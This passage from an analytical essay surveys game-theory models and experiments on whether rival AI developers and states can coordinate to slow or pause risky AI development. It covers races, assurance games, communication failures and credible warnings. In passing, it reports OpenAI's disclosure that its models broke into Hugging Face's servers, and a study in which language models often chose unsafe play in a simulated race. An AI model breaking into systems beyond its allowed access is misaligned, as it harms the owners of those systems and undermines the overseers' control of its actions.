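Tan's race continues because winning is worth more than losing. If the two countries agreed in advance to split the value of a safe system equally, the leader would gain nothing over the follower and would still have to bear I, so the suicide region would disappear.

### Racing can also create the danger

In the two-laboratory example, p is the same whether one laboratory builds or both do, so the second adds no danger by joining, and together the two lose 18p either way. This simplifies the arithmetic but is hard to believe, because a laboratory with a rival close behind has less time to test.

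Suppose that p is 20 percent if both build, but only 5 percent if one builds alone and can take its time. Building alone is then worth 0.5 and pausing alone −1.4, while both still get −1.8 if they race. Now A wants to build if B pauses and to pause if B builds. This is the game of chicken, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give way. Pausing alone beats racing whenever a lone builder can get the risk below 10 percent. So a laboratory that trusted its rival to be careful when it no longer had to race might pause even without a promise in return, though both would prefer to be the one that keeps building.

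The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres on the link between racing and danger. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

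They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI, which has a positive expected payoff in smaller markets, has negative expected value. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the cancellation effect again, but here having more competitors also makes the prize worse, because it pushes every firm to move faster.

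Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety alongside its other work. A government that restricted computing power in such a market could make AGI more dangerous.

In this model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and the race may end up better for all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, is less encouraging. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would if a rule bound everyone.

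Gan also tries to measure how much of the damage comes from competition for the prize. The paper models three laboratories going through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. When they follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the probability is 4.1 percent. If all three must devote a quarter of their computing power to safety but can still race, the probability falls only to 53.6 percent.

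Catastrophe is more likely when the three laboratories race than under the common rule, for two reasons. The laboratories compete for a prize, and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed could do to all three. Removing the competition first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability. Removing it second closes much less, because laboratories that already count the harm to all three respond less strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap. That average falls to 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75.

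These figures aren't estimates of the real race. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses explain why a laboratory would turn down a reduction of up to 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to competition because the model includes no other reason to race. In reality, a laboratory might race because it thinks the danger is small, and this method would wrongly attribute that decision to competition.

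### Firms that can watch each other

In the models so far, a developer that breaks away gets a head start. Fudenberg and Koh remove that head start. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each sees the other's capability. Safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, and the danger begins only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

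Firms could race at full speed forever, or they could follow a pacing strategy. Under pacing, two tied firms that are level with safety research advance together at speed g, so they run no risk. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if waiting is in the leader's interest.

Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety line exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing risk makes it. As before, α is how strongly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how strongly they shrink with its rival's capability.

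| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing what two tied firms get when both race with what they get when both pace. When both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they accept the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, both firms earn more by racing, though the rest of society could be much worse off. The firms are then not in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither would prefer that both slow down.

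Whenever the firms prefer pacing together to racing together, pacing together is also an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because no firm can get a head start. If one speeds up, its rival speeds up at the same moment, so the best it can get by breaking away is a race, which it likes less than pacing. Firms that can hide their progress for a while do get a head start, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

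Between the cutoffs, the firms may still race. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. By their formulas, two tied firms on the safety line would each get 0.40 by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing, measured per unit of their current profits. If one firm has a small lead and its rival races whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Slowing down provides a short period of safety but loses the lead, and leaves the firm about 1.5 percent worse off. That small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though each gets about a seventh less than it would by pacing together.

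Above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down even if its rival never will. It gives up growth in its own profits at the rate (1 − g)α but avoids a larger hazard. This cannot happen in the two-laboratory example, where A's pause leaves B free to build an equally dangerous system at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can make the world safer on its own because all the danger comes from the most advanced firm, which is the leader itself until a rival overtakes it.

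Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep to the safety line give up little growth. In this model, firms can also start pacing too late. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long, and is itself so dangerous, that firms keep racing even when they follow the pacing strategy.

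### Could a state stop out of self-interest?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that teams in this model push each other into cutting safety precautions, much as companies do in Askell and colleagues' account. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Teams differ in enmity, which is how much they mind a rival's victory.

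Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that if disaster is treated this way, the worst catastrophe can be no worse than complete subordination to an enemy, so a state has no more reason to fear extinction than such a defeat. In their own model, the harm from catastrophe can exceed the benefit of victory, and they argue that when it does, a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest.

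Two states each choose to pause or to race. A safe victory is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. A racing state has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, its system causes catastrophe with probability 15 percent, at a cost of C to both. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

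- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

On this scale the two laboratories' catastrophe is a loss of 4, which puts it in the middle range that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the same answer for a risk of 15 percent.

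When states are unequal, another outcome is possible, called "Subversion". Suppose that one state would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state does better by pausing, even though it knows its rival will race, because it is likely enough to win without taking the risk. The weaker state keeps racing because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

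Whether a state would stop alone depends on what a pause means. In this model, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time, with a safe system. Pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to a little over 12. That sounds more like slow and careful development than a moratorium. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, the catastrophe term would cancel out exactly as it does for Tan, and no value of C would make a state stop while an equally capable rival raced. The middle range would remain, though, because a state whose rival pauses can always prevent catastrophe by pausing too.

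Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions of C are rising, and that a moratorium may be closer than people usually assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since. This is good evidence that more people worry about AI, but weaker evidence about C, which measures how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. A government can sign a declaration of concern without having decided how it would weigh the two.

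### What the different answers depend on

The models disagree partly because they differ on what happens if only one side stops. In the two-laboratory example and in Tan's model, a developer that pauses alone gives up the prize to its rival and removes none of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can remove all of the danger for a while by pausing, and in Roussel's, a state that pauses removes some of it. The more danger a developer can remove by itself, the less it needs to trust others. A company with a long lead may be able to remove a lot by itself, but one of several companies with nearly equal systems probably can't, because the others can soon build whatever it refuses to build.

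The rest comes from different assumptions about whether a developer's choice can affect its rival's. Tan assumes it can't, and finds that no catastrophe is bad enough to stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh assume rivals see and respond to every move, and find that restraint is possible whenever it benefits both firms. Real laboratories see each other's released products but only some of each other's unreleased work, so they fall between these two assumptions.

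It is hard to tell from developers' behaviour whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In both games, a country that expects its rival to race wants to race too, so Bessent's explanation that the United States can't pause because China won't fits both equally well. The games differ in what a country would do if it were sure its rival had stopped, and no government has been in a position to show what it would do then.

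Most of these models also assume that the players agree on the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and dangers, and they note that their model leaves out differing perceptions. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the cost of catastrophe to future work. Tan's saviour premium is an exception, but it covers only the belief that one's own system is safer. Laboratory A originally put p at 5 percent and B put it at 20. A therefore sees a prisoner's dilemma and would build even if it were certain that B had paused, while B sees an assurance game and would prefer to pause if A did.

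## Why might developers who all prefer restraint still not restrain themselves?

Suppose Laboratory A comes to share B's worry, so that both now put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. The race is then an assurance game for both. Both could still build, because each has to decide without being certain what the other will do.

### How sure does a laboratory need to be?

Let t be the probability that A gives to B's pausing. With the payoffs of the two-laboratory race, A expects

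pausing: (1 − t)(−1 − 8p)

building: t(1 − 10p) + (1 − t)(−9p).

Pausing is A's best choice when t is greater than

(1 − p) / (9p).

The numerator is the value of a prize of 1 that the winner enjoys only if its system is safe. The denominator is the expected harm from catastrophe.

| Risk of catastrophe | Loss to each if both build | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 100% |
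| 12% | 1.08 | 81% |
| 15% | 1.35 | 63% |
| 18.2% | 1.64 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.80 | 44% |
| 50% | 4.50 | 11% |

At 12 percent, pausing together rather than building together leaves each laboratory 1.08 better off, which is more than victory is worth. But if A is only 80 percent sure that B will pause, it expects −0.39 from pausing and −0.38 from building, so it rationally builds even though it is right to think that B probably wants to pause.

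The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used the term "risk dominant" for the equilibrium that does better under this kind of doubt. In a game like this one, it is the equilibrium whose action is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to pause or build. Pausing together becomes risk dominant when the risk passes about 18.2 percent, because the confidence required to pause then falls below 50 percent. Between 10 and 18.2 percent, both laboratories would be better off pausing together, but building is the better bet for a laboratory that has no idea what its rival will do.

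### Why private reassurance can fall short

Talking to each other might not be enough for the laboratories to coordinate. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described the electronic mail game, in which two players exchange only true messages and still fail to coordinate. In *Rubinstein's Proof*, Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) work through a numerical example of the game that applies easily to two laboratories.

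The next generation of AI has a 51 percent chance of being harmless, in which case both laboratories want to build, and each gets 2 if both do. It has a 49 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case each gets 2 if both pause, but a laboratory that builds gets 0. In either case, a laboratory that pauses while the other builds gets −4.

Only Laboratory 1 learns which case is true. If the technology is dangerous, its computer automatically sends a message to Laboratory 2, whose computer confirms it. Laboratory 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message gets lost. In this example, 1 percent of messages get lost. Each laboratory sees how many messages its own computer has sent.

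If Laboratory 2 receives nothing, the technology is almost certainly harmless, so Laboratory 2 builds. Suppose Laboratory 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either its message or the confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.25 percent, because a confirmation is sent only if the message arrives. If the message never arrived, Laboratory 2 is building. Pausing is therefore worth at most about −1 to Laboratory 1, and building is worth 0, so Laboratory 1 builds even though it knows about the danger.

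If Laboratory 2 received the warning, confirmed it and then heard nothing more, it knows about the danger and knows that Laboratory 1 does too. But its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than Laboratory 1's next reply, and if Laboratory 1 never got the confirmation, it builds. So Laboratory 2 builds as well. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so both laboratories build however long the exchange lasts. With these numbers, the average exchange lasts about a hundred messages.

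The argument works because a laboratory in this game needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will pause before it pauses itself, and the silence at the end of an exchange always leaves one laboratory slightly less than half confident. If pausing required only 44 percent confidence, as it does in the two-laboratory race at a risk of 20 percent, the argument would fail at its first step, and the laboratories could plan to pause as soon as one warning got through. The game is therefore a problem when building is risk dominant. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the game, finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing and more than two players.

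*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) cites several experiments in which many participants did not behave like this and coordinated after a few messages. Lederman attributes the difference to the game's assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Without it, one of two generals planning a joint attack can think that any sensible person would attack after three messages, and attack too. A chief executive could reason the same way about a rival, so Rubinstein's game poorly predicts what two executives would do after a long and friendly correspondence. But it does show that a risky joint step can require more than both parties knowing something and knowing that they both know it.

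### Small errors about the danger

Two laboratories may agree that the risk is above 10 percent and still estimate it slightly differently. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. It proves that in games with two players and two actions, players who rule out bad strategies one step at a time must end up at the risk-dominant outcome as the errors shrink towards zero.

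Suppose that two laboratories each estimate p with a typical error of one percentage point and have no other information about it. A laboratory whose estimate is below 10 percent builds regardless of what its rival does. A laboratory with an estimate of 10.5 percent would prefer that both pause, but it would need to be about 95 percent sure that its rival will pause, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival's estimate is below 10 percent. So it builds too. By the same reasoning, any laboratory with an estimate below about 11.4 percent builds. Knowing that, any laboratory with an estimate below about 12.5 percent also builds, and the threshold keeps rising in this way until it stops near 18 percent.

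If the true risk is 15 percent, both laboratories are almost certain that it is above 10 percent, and each is nearly as certain that the other thinks so. Both would be far better off pausing together, but building is still the only choice that the argument does not rule out. Each laboratory fears that its rival will build out of fear that its own rival will build, and this chain of fears ends with a laboratory that really would prefer to build.

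*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) introduces the theory with two people deciding whether to make an investment that pays more if the other invests too. Very bad news makes staying out best whatever the other does, and very good news makes investing best whatever the other does. Reasoning inward from both extremes leads to a single threshold between staying out and investing. The two-laboratory race has only the bad extreme, because a laboratory whose rival is building always prefers to build. Small errors in judging the danger therefore rule out pausing below about 18 percent, but they don't rule out building above it. Ruling out building would require some level of danger at which a developer would stop even if its rival didn't, as there is in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues.

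All of this depends on the errors being private. Morris and Shin point out that people learn from a public announcement what others have heard as well as what is true, so markets can sensibly react strongly even when a central banker says nothing new. If both laboratories read the same published estimate of 15 percent, neither has to wonder whether the other saw 9, and pausing together becomes possible again, though building together remains possible too. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list among the criticisms of the theory that public information can bring back the multiple outcomes that private errors had removed. The Pacing the Frontier letter was public in this sense. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

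### When one person can spoil it for everyone

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each student's earnings rose with the lowest number in the group and fell with their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 for the round. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

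A student who expected everyone else to choose 7 did best by choosing 7, so there was no temptation to cheat. In the first round, 31 percent of the 107 students chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 percent were choosing 1. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what others will do.

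The doubt was reasonable, because if 1 and 7 were the only choices, a student would need to be at least 50 percent sure that everyone else would choose 7 to justify choosing it too. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, that means being more than 95 percent sure of each person. Students who kept the same partner usually did reach 7. An AI race resembles this game to the extent that one laboratory that keeps building is enough to destroy the benefit of everyone else's pause, which suggests that two leading laboratories would have a much better chance of coordinating than a dozen. But unlike executives, the students couldn't talk to each other, and they were risking only small amounts of money.

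### Avoiding a catastrophe when nobody knows where it begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, communicate in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. The chips stood for efforts to prevent a disaster, and each one bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If a group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and announced what they would contribute, but neither was binding.

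When the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight out of ten avoided the catastrophe. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen of them had contributed so little that it was certain, and the other four had left themselves at least an 80 percent chance of it.

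Uncertainty about the threshold turns this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the nine other students contribute 15 each, the tenth student's 15 chips decide whether the group is safe, so the student will spend €6 on them to avoid losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs its buyer €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the buyer, even though it is worth €2 to the group.

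By the same calculation, the incentive to cooperate should remain if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips and disappear if it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
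|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

(The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they may not be independent confirmation.)

With the range 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid catastrophe still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With 140 to 160, every group suffered catastrophe. Students were also less honest when the range was too wide to sustain cooperation, and used their pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

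AI developers are probably far too uncertain about where the danger begins to coordinate on restraint. They may agree that a sufficiently capable system could be fatal, but nobody can say how capable that is, and each small advance adds only a little to the apparent danger. The experiment also suggests that they don't need to determine exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. Better evidence about where the danger begins would help more, though a modest improvement might achieve almost nothing if too much uncertainty remained. Even an uncertain threshold may help somewhat, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face one than when there is no threshold.

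Unlike the students in each group, who all had the same information about the threshold, laboratories hold different evidence about it. A laboratory that thinks the threshold is far away has an additional reason to keep going.

### People and language models in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play an AI race, each in the role of a company, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a company could develop safely and move forward 1 step, or develop unsafely, move forward 1.5 steps and earn more for that round. Races lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, which was split equally if the two tied.

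A company that won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe. For a company that was unsafe in every round, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

In the 60 percent version, two companies that are always safe can expect about 59 each, while two that are always unsafe can expect about 27 each. In the 90 percent version, the payoff for two that are always unsafe drops to about 7 each. Participants still often chose the unsafe option, and the researchers found no difference between the two versions, contrary to their preregistered prediction. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe play either.

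The rival's last move did predict whether a participant would play unsafe. When the two companies were level and the participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would be unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just made an unsafe move. The evidence for the "falling behind" in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were ahead after a safe round tended to be more careful, but that result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect.

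The experiment also leaves out the shared interest in survival. A setback ruins only the company that took the risk, and a company that loses the race faces no setback. So the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a catastrophe that would hit everyone. It does offer some evidence that people match a rival's recklessness even at risk to themselves.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Among the models prompted with personas that had different attitudes to risk, unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage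 points higher with the boldest persona than with the most cautious.

The models' choices are worse evidence about laboratories than the students' choices are, partly because it isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. The results also depend so heavily on the model and the prompt that someone using them to forecast a real AI race could get almost any answer.

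### Is this an easy problem after all?

Two developers in an assurance game will both hold back if each is confident enough that the other will, and some people think that confidence should be easy to get. Katzke and Futerman, who call the game a "trust dilemma", argue that a state never needs to be certain its rival will cooperate, and that it needs less confidence as racing becomes more dangerous. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to its rival, but this contradicts their text, so the two numbers were presumably swapped. With the swap corrected, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will.

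If so little confidence is enough, verification can be far from perfect, and Katzke and Futerman expect it to be fairly good. A project to build superintelligence would need vast data centres that rivals could see from outside, and whistleblowers and independent auditors could provide more evidence. Inspections often fail in arms control because they reveal too many other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would matter less for superintelligence, since the project would look different from ordinary commercial AI and nobody's economy would yet depend on it. They acknowledge that their case weakens if developers learn to train such systems with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many sites.

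But the 11 percent figure depends on payoffin which racing against a developer that cooperates and being the developer that cooperates differ by only 2, on a scale where peace is worth 10. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. The United States builds, because it is only 80 percent sure that China will hold back and would need to be 90 percent sure. The two-laboratory race gives a similar result if losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe, with a payoff of −9 instead of −1. The confidence needed then rises from 44 to 80 percent when the risk is 20 percent, and from 81 to 96 percent when the risk is 12 percent.

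They also suggest that two states could establish trust just by showing each other that they were reliably rational. But a state can't infer from its rival's rationality which of the two equilibria the rival expects, and in Rubinstein's game the players fail to coordinate because they are perfectly confident in each other's rationality.

*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) argues that the leaders of AI companies aren't "bringing their A game" to arranging a pause. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI endangers humanity, and Grace considers them rich, clever and extraordinarily good at getting things done. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four of them decided together that they wanted one. They would also need China's leader to agree, but Grace sees no obvious reason why they couldn't talk to him or offer him something he wants.

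Much of the theory supports Grace. Five people in a room can each see the others hear what is said, so they don't have to exchange confirmations by unreliable email. This brings them much closer to the common knowledge that private messages can't create. They are also a much smaller group than the students who ended up choosing 1.

Executives who agree to hold back may be unable to make their companies do so. A reply to the post, reproduced in the discussion of *An easy coordination problem*, argues that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have borrowed power, which they may keep only while their companies continue to make progress. Another commenter notes that chief executives control their companies less than they like people to think. If an executive who paused might be replaced by one who wouldn't, the other developers can't fully rely on even a sincere commitment. Suppose that if one of the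 five developers keeps building, the rest are back in the position of the laboratory that paused alone. Each developer then has to trust four others. If each of the four is 90 percent reliable, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them hold back is 66 percent. That is more than enough at a risk of 20 percent, where the required chance is 44 percent. At a risk of 12 percent, the required chance is 81 percent, and each would have to be about 95 percent reliable.

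Another commenter doubts that the leaders want a pause at all. They may overestimate their chances of winning, as governments often have before wars, or they may prefer a 49 percent chance of controlling the world to a guaranteed half share. Outsiders can't tell whether this is so from the fact that the meeting hasn't happened, because an executive who would rather win and one who would love to pause but expects the others to refuse both have little reason to call it.

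## When would a developer believe a rival's warning?

Suppose the leaders of the main AI companies meet, and one of them says their own company's newest model behaved alarmingly in tests nobody else has seen. The others would want to know this if it were true. But they also know that the speaker's company would gain if they slowed down, so they have to decide how much of the warning to believe.

### How much a biased warning can convey

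Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gave the standard analysis of this problem. In the paper's model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and can convey it only by cheap talk. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

Let Laboratory A be the sender and Laboratory B the receiver. A has learned θ, the danger from the next generation of AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. B knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. B chooses a level of caution, a, and wants it to match the danger, so B's loss is (a − θ)². A wants B to be somewhat more cautious than that, so A's loss is (a − θ − b)². The bias, b, is the gap between the level of caution A wants from B and the level B would choose if it also knew θ.

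Suppose b is 0.05 and A can report any number. If the danger is 0.30, A wants B to choose 0.35, so A would report 0.35 if B believed its reports. B would learn to subtract 0.05, A would then report 0.40, and the adjustments would continue, so A can't credibly report an exact number.

Vaguer reports can. Suppose A says only "low", "medium" or "high", and B responds to each with the middle of the range it covers. For A to use the words honestly, it must be indifferent between two neighbouring words when the danger lies exactly on the border between them. At a border m, A wants caution of m + b, so m + b has to lie halfway between B's two responses. If the range below the border has length L and the range above it has length R, B's responses are m − L/2 and m + R/2, and the point halfway between them is m + (R − L)/4. Setting this equal to m + b gives

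R = L + 4b.

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N messages and the lowest range has length L, the lengths add up to N·L + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so A can use at most three. "Low" covers dangers up to about 0.13, "medium" those from 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" those above 0.47. B responds to these messages with caution of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73, respectively.

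The ranges widen towards the top because A wants more caution than B does, so A's messages are least precise about the worst dangers. B can take "low" almost literally, since A has no motive to understate the danger. But "high" has to cover everything from moderate danger to near-certain disaster. If the danger is 0.95, A can only send the message it would have sent at 0.50, and B again chooses 0.73.

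| Bias | Most messages possible | Dangers covered by the most alarming message | B's expected loss, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, A's words convey nothing. Even with a small bias, the table gives only the most that talk can achieve. If B ignores every message, A has no reason to choose its words carefully, and B is then right to ignore them, so an equilibrium without any communication always exists. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission*, found errors in the original proof that these divided-up equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

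This hurts the sender too. With a bias of 0.05, A's expected loss is about seven times what it would be if A could commit to telling the exact truth. So a laboratory tempted to exaggerate might well pay for a way to prove that it hasn't.

### How biased is a rival laboratory?

A bias of 0.05 is probably too small for a competitor. It implies that when the danger is 0.30, A would consider any caution above 0.35 excessive, even from a rival. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits always fall as its rival's capability grows, so a firm would like its rival to stop advancing unless the rival's slowness hurts it. If A wants as much caution as it can get from B at every level of danger, it will always send whichever message produces the most, and B will learn nothing. B can learn from A's messages only if A would sometimes prefer that B didn't overreact.

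If developer A warns its rival B of a danger, the warning could also hurt A by bringing in regulators who slow both companies down or by scaring away customers they share. The more A has to share in the caution it asks for, the smaller its bias. B should therefore take a warning more seriously when A asks for a rule that would bind them both than when A asks only B to stop.

The fixed bias is also a simplification, because two laboratories might disagree about how to handle a moderate danger but agree completely about an obvious one. If the bias shrinks as the danger grows, the most alarming messages can be more precise than the table shows.

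When a laboratory reports to a government that might restrict it, the bias is reversed, because the laboratory wants less caution than the government does. With a bias of the same size, the borders move to about 0.53 and 0.87, and the reassuring message is now the vague one. A government can therefore take a company's alarm about its own product fairly literally, but it learns much less from assurances of safety. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers was credible for this reason, at least to the extent that it embarrassed the company more than it advertised the models' abilities.

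### Promises to pause

Developers could also make promises to each other, such as "we will pause if you do". Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise carries no information if the speaker wants the listener to cooperate regardless of what the speaker plans to do, because the speaker would make the promise either way.

The two-laboratory race has this property. These are A's payoffs when the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent:

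| | B pauses | B builds | What A gains if B pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plans to pause** | 0 | −2.60 | 2.60 |
| **A plans to build** | −1.00 | −1.80 | 0.80 |

A is better off if B pauses, whatever A itself plans to do. If p is the risk of catastrophe, A's gains under its two plans are 1 + 8p and 1 − p, which are both positive unless catastrophe is certain. So B learns from A's promise only that A wants B to pause, which B already knew.

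Adding a warning to the promise doesn't help. Suppose A knows whether the risk is 5 or 20 percent and B does not. A announces that the risk is 20 percent and that it will pause. If the risk is 20 percent, A may be sincere. If it is 5 percent, A still benefits if B believes the announcement, because A could then build alone and get 0.50 instead of −0.45 from a race. B would hear the same announcement in either case, so it shouldn't change B's beliefs. B should pause only if it already gave the higher risk a probability of at least 49 percent, and even that threshold assumes A would keep its promise when the risk is high.

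*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's argument on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. In each of ten rounds, with a new partner every time, a player chose Red or Blue. If both chose Red, each earned 1,000 points, but a player who chose Red alone earned nothing. In one game, a player who chose Blue earned 800 points whatever the partner did. In the other, a player who chose Blue earned 900 if the partner chose Red and 700 if the partner chose Blue, so in this game alone, a player who intended to choose Blue gained by persuading the partner to choose Red. Some groups played in silence, while in others the players first made non-binding announcements of what they intended to choose.

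| | Blue always pays 800 | Blue pays more if the partner chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
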